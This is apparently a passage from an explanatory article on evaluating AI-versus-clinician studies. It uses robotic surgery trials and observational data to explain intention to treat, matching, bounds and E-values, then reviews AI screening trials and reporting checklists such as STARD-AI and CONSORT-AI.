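Even a randomised trial can become unfair if cases drop out. Trial statisticians therefore analyse each patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened later, a rule called intention to treat. For an AI system, this means that researchers count abstentions and handovers in its results and report its coverage alongside its accuracy.

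Robotic surgery has a close parallel to the handover from AI to human. A surgeon, not an AI, steers the robot's arms from a console, and sometimes has to convert to open surgery, with a large incision. *Early experience with robotic pancreatoduodenectomy versus open pancreatoduodenectomy*, by de Graaf, Zwart and colleagues, compared the two ways of removing the head of the pancreas in the Netherlands. Surgeons converted 7.3% of the robotic operations, and the researchers correctly counted these as robotic.

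Whether a study groups cases by the method they started with or the one they finished with can reverse its result. Suppose surgeons start 700 operations with a robot and 700 as open surgery. They convert 50 of the robotic operations to open surgery, and 30 of those 50 patients have major complications. The complication rate among the other patients is 36% in both groups. If the analyst groups operations by how they started, the rate is 37.7% for robotic surgery and 36.0% for open surgery. If the analyst moves the converted patients to the open group, the robotic rate falls to 36.0% and the open rate rises to 37.6%. An AI that passes its worst cases to a person can look better in the same way if the study counts those cases as the person's.

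### Adjusting only where both sides have cases

Often the cases were not randomised and the two sides saw different ones, so the best remaining option is to adjust for recorded differences and compare only the kinds of case that both sides handled. In the Dutch data, 701 patients had robotic surgery and 4,447 had open surgery. Scans had shown the tumour touching major blood vessels in 28% of the open patients but only 15% of the robotic ones. De Graaf and colleagues used about a dozen recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of having the robotic operation, then paired robotic and open patients with similar probabilities. They matched 698 of the 701 robotic patients and left out the 3,749 unmatched open patients.

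The result applies to the kind of patient who got the robot, not to the many with more difficult tumours. It also depends on the recorded characteristics being enough to account for differences between the patient groups. De Graaf and colleagues point out that selection can favour or disfavour the robot. Surgeons new to the robot pick fit patients, which makes it look better, but they also pick patients with small tumours and a soft pancreas, who are more likely to have a leak after surgery.

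### How large would a hidden difference have to be?

Bounds and sensitivity analysis don't remove any bias. They show how much of it a result could survive.

A bound fills in missing data with the worst possible values for the claim being tested. *Robotic versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy (PORTAL)*, a Chinese trial published in 2026, randomly assigned 268 patients to robotic or open surgery and excluded 14 from the analysis because they had no operation. Complications that needed at least drug treatment affected 31 of the 132 remaining robotic patients (23.5%) and 42 of the 122 remaining open-surgery patients (34.4%). Ten of the excluded patients were in the robotic group and four were in the open group. If all ten had had such a complication and none of the four had, the rates would be 28.9% and 33.3%. The robotic group's rate would still be lower, but the difference could easily be due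 to chance.

For differences in severity that nobody recorded, Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple measure in 2017, the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR, the risk ratio, is how many times as common the outcome is on one side as on the other. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst first inverts it, so 0.5 becomes 2. A hidden factor can explain away the whole result if it is E times as common on one side and makes the outcome E times as likely. If either number is smaller than E, the other has to be larger.

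In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI support, which gives an E-value of 1.176 + √(1.176 × 0.176), or 1.63. This is a minimum, and it is enough only if nearly every scan in the AI group has the hidden feature. A rarer feature would have to be split much more unevenly between the groups. For example, a feature that makes cancer five times as likely and appears in 2% of the scans read without AI would have to appear in 6.8% of those read with it. The slightly lower recall rate in the AI group makes such a large imbalance unlikely.

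The E-value covers only hidden differences between the cases, so a study can have a high E-value and still use biased graders or badly equipped experts.

### Adjustment against randomisation: surgical robots

Surgical robots are a good test of these methods because researchers have compared them with other surgery both with and without randomisation. In one randomised comparison, the PORTAL trial, human surgeons performed the operations in both groups, so the trial compared two sets of tools. Some news coverage still treats such results as a contest between robots and doctors. *机器人超过人类医生预言成真？* (钱, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, introduces the trial with Elon Musk's prediction that robots will soon surpass the best human surgeons.

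Non-randomised comparisons published in autumn 2026 generally favoured robotic surgery. *Fewer severe complications with robotic emergency surgery* (2026), in the surgical newsletter STITCHES, summarises a study of 58,940 older adults who needed urgent abdominal surgery. The 1,832 who had a robotic operation had fewer severe complications and went home more often. Surgeons converted 6.2% of the robotic operations to open surgery, compared with 12.9% of laparoscopic ones, in which the surgeon holds the keyhole instruments directly. However, surgeons chose which patients had robotic surgery, and they chose it for only 3%.

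STITCHES's *Robotic repair of emergency inguinal hernias shortens stays and cuts complications* (2026) covers 7,497 cases. Before adjustment, 4.0% of robotic patients and 9.1% of open patients had major complications. The E-value for that gap is about 4, so an unmeasured factor would need strong links to both the choice of surgery and complications to explain it fully. A hernia that has cut off the blood supply to the bowel could be such a factor, because it makes complications much more likely and is a strong reason to operate openly. Adjustment also cut the robotic patients' advantage in length of stay from 35% (2.0 days against 3.1) to 18.6%.

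STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026) gives unadjusted rates of 0.27 injuries per 1,000 robotic gallbladder removals and 0.79 per 1,000 laparoscopic ones. There were only 20 injuries among 32,740 patients, or about three robotic and 17 laparoscopic at those rates. If the two methods were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the robot about one time in 20. The count also includes only injuries noticed before the patient went home.

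The randomised evidence from the same autumn was much less favourable. STITCHES's *Robotic pancreatoduodenectomy is as safe as open surgery and speeds recovery* (2026) reports on four pooled trials of pancreatic surgery in 745 patients. Major complications followed 34% of robotic operations and 32% of open ones, though patients who had robotic surgery recovered about two days sooner.

The randomised trials don't establish that the robot's advantage in the emergency study was selection bias, because the operations were different. The trials covered a long, planned operation at 25 experienced centres and compared the robot with open surgery. The emergency study covered older people with urgent problems, and its conversion figures compare the robot with laparoscopic surgery. The robot may help in one situation and not in the other. Its benefit can also vary within one operation. Painter (2026),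 in *Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more*, reports that among surgeons skilled in both methods, the gains in gallbladder surgery were concentrated in difficult cases and heavier patients, and there was no gain in easier cases in leaner patients.

### One operation studied both ways

Pancreatic surgery allows a closer comparison. In the matched Dutch data, 40.3% of robotic patients and 36.2% of open ones had major complications, a difference that could be due to chance. In the four pooled trials, the rates were 34% and 32%. Menso, Bruna and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness Analysis of Robotic Versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy (DIPLOMA-2)*, followed the patients of a European trial for six months and found rates of 56.5% and 55.1%. The matched and randomised data both indicate that the robot doesn't reduce major complications by much, if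 at all. The pooled trials have a margin of error of roughly seven points, so they can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Randomised trials also have weaknesses. DIPLOMA-2 randomly assigned 190 patients to keyhole surgery, but 20 of them had laparoscopic operations without the robot, and the cost analysis left them out. The median first hospital stay was three days shorter with the robot (9 days against 12), but when the researchers included readmissions, the gap was two days (13 against 15) and no longer statistically significant.

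*Comparing Operative Outcomes and Resection Quality in Robotic vs Open Pancreaticoduodenectomy* (2025), which was less selective about the studies it included, combined 41 studies with 54,287 patients and found 9% fewer complications of any kind with robotic surgery. The trials were small and could have supplied only a tiny fraction of those patients. Part of the 9% may still be real, because it covers all complications rather than only major ones, and the robotic group in PORTAL also had somewhat fewer complications overall (31.1% against 36.1%).

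Hoshino, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Difference in surgical outcomes of rectal cancer by study design*, collected 59 studies comparing robotic with laparoscopic surgery and pooled each type of study separately.

| Type of study | Patients in the complications analysis | Risk of complications, robotic ÷ laparoscopic | Difference in hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted cohorts | 4,913 | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.92) | 1.11 days shorter |
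| Matched patients | 2,582 | 1.01 (0.89 to 1.15) | 0.59 days shorter |
| Randomised trials | 895 | 1.12 (0.91 to 1.38) | 0.28 days shorter |

Without adjustment, the robot seems to prevent one complication in six. With matching, that benefit disappears, and the trials found slightly more complications with the robot. The gap between the cohorts and the trials is probably not due to chance, since one that large would arise by chance only about once in 80 times. Matching removed most of the apparent bias for complications and about 60% of it for hospital stay. The cohorts' estimate has a low E-value of 1.7, which means an unmeasured factor could explain the whole effect if it had a risk ratio of 1.7 with both the choice of treatment and complications. For comparison, diabetes alone multiplied the odds of death by 1.92 in New York's model for bypass surgery.

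The type of study made little difference to other outcomes. The risk of a leak where the surgeon had rejoined the bowel was nearly the same with either method in all three types of study (ratios of 0.94 to 0.97). Hoshino and colleagues conclude that matched studies often agree with trials and occasionally exaggerate the benefit. Matching did better here than adjustment did in the experiment by Deeks and colleagues, perhaps because surgeons choose a method largely on recorded factors, such as the tumour's position and stage.

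*Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* notes that more than half of the randomised patients in the complications analysis came from one trial, ROLARR, whose surgeons had varying experience with the robot. In the later and larger Chinese REAL trial, with 1,171 patients, the robotic group had fewer complications within 30 days. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* reports that REAL required its surgeons to have finished learning the technique, and that cancer came back locally within three years in 1.6% of robotic patients and 4.0% of laparoscopic ones. The old cohort studies may therefore have been right that the robot helps, at least when surgeons are practised with it, even though their method was poor. A trial's result applies to the people and tools in it, so a fair trial of an AI system can have the same limitation if its users have barely learned to operate it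 or a better model has since replaced it.

Observational studies also found larger benefits than randomised trials across other operations. Patel, Yankovsky and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Real-World Evidence Complement Randomized Controlled Trials Evidence?*, pooled 33 trials and 121 observational studies of seven procedures. Compared with open surgery, robotic surgery had 30% lower odds of complications in the trials and 44% lower odds in the observational studies. For several outcomes, only the observational studies found a benefit. Patel and colleagues see these results as complementing the trials. The observational studies may have been large enough to detect small benefits that the trials missed, but they would also pick up small biases, and the rectal cancer results give reason to suspect some bias.

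### What the stronger designs have found for AI

MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, enrolled more than 105,000 women. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. One radiologist read most scans, and two read the riskiest. Kristina Lång and colleagues found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with the usual two readers. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support.

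The trial randomly assigned 105,000 women to screening with or without AI support and followed both groups equally, so cancers that appeared between screening rounds give a fair comparison of what each method missed. The margin of error ran from 35% fewer of these cancers with AI support to 18% more, because they are too rare for a trial of this size to give a precise estimate.

In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan and radiologists decided whom to call back, so the trial tested AI support and can't show whether the AI would do better alone. Its result is still a rough check on PRAIM, an observational study. The adjusted gain in PRAIM was about one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, compared with 1.4 in MASAI. The programmes used AI differently, but PRAIM doesn't seem to have overestimated the gain.

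The evidence is thinner for AI that talks to patients or advises on treatment. Handler cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, of which only 5% used real patient data and nearly half used exam-style questions. Neither the study of Google's AMIE in real patients nor K Health's randomised the patients, and only the AMIE study had blinded evaluators. The insulin trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite did randomise its patients, but it had only 32 and compared the AI with standard care, not with a specialist adjusting the dose every day.

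Findings from Kenya show how a result can change with the outcome researchers choose. According to Handler, an AI system from OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health reviewed urgent care visits in the background and reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of patients. The randomised trial in Kenyan clinics found no drop in failed treatments, perhaps because most patients would have recovered anyway.

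The review that Handler summarises concludes that AI helps most as a teammate, not as a replacement. Her evidence mostly compares clinicians with and without AI. Such studies can show that AI support helps, but they can't show that the pair beats AI alone because no group used AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues claim the opposite, that human checking will make the results worse, and these studies can't confirm that either. A trial would need to compare clinicians alone, AI alone, and both together. Ethics committees would reasonably refuse to let an AI act alone on dangerous conditions, but trials could start with low-risk tasks such as renewing routine prescriptions.

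### What the guidelines require

Several checklists now cover how researchers should report or assess studies like these. The main one for diagnostic accuracy is STARD-AI, which Viknesh Sounderajah and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 after consulting more than 240 people. It adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist, STARD. Researchers have to state:

- the eligibility criteria, and whether the cases were consecutive, random or simply convenient
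- how severe the disease was in the people who had it, and what was wrong with the people who didn't
- how many cases dropped out at each stage, and how they treated missing and inconclusive results
- whether those who determined the true diagnosis knew the test result.

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline whose AI items cover the source and preparation of the data, how researchers evaluated the system, and whether it might work less well for some groups of people. Complying with it lets readers see selection bias but doesn't remove it. A study of hand-picked journal puzzles can comply fully, as long as the paper discloses that they were hand-picked.

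PROBAST+AI, which Karel Moons and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, helps reviewers judge how likely a prediction model's results are to be biased. It has 18 questions about a model's evaluation, grouped under participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the researchers excluded people for good reasons and determined the outcome the same way for everyone. They use the tool to assess a model on its own, though, not to compare it with doctors.

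The closest match for contests between AI and doctors is QUADAS-C, a 2021 tool for assessing studies that compare two diagnostic tests. Reviewers can treat the doctor as one of the tests. They then check whether every patient had both tests or was randomly assigned to one, and whether the people reading one test knew the result of the other. For randomised trials, CONSORT-AI (2020) requires researchers to give entry criteria for the data as well as the patients, say what happened when the data was too poor for the AI to use, and analyse the AI's errors. The underlying CONSORT checklist also requires enough detail about each group's treatment for others to repeat it. In a comparison with experts, that should include who the experts were and what they could look up.

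Most of this guidance focuses more on cases than on human comparators. Abou Mrad and colleagues are more specific, though they write about checking AI graders. They want several clinicians to judge the same cases independently under the same rules. They also want researchers to publish their case exclusion rules and to report random samples separately from samples enriched with high-risk cases.

### Questions to ask about any claim

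1. Where did the cases come from, and did anyone choose them because people or AI had found them hard?
2. Did both sides handle the same cases? If not, did chance decide who got which?
3. How many cases were eligible, and how many of them does the success rate include?
4. Who were the experts, what could they look up, and would they normally handle such cases?
5. Who decided which answers were right, and did they know whose answers they were grading?
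6. If only the AI flagged a case, could anyone have found out whether it was right?
7. Did the AI work alone, or did a person choose its cases, supervise it or correct it?
8. How different could the two sides' cases be in ways nobody recorded, and would that be enough to erase the lead?
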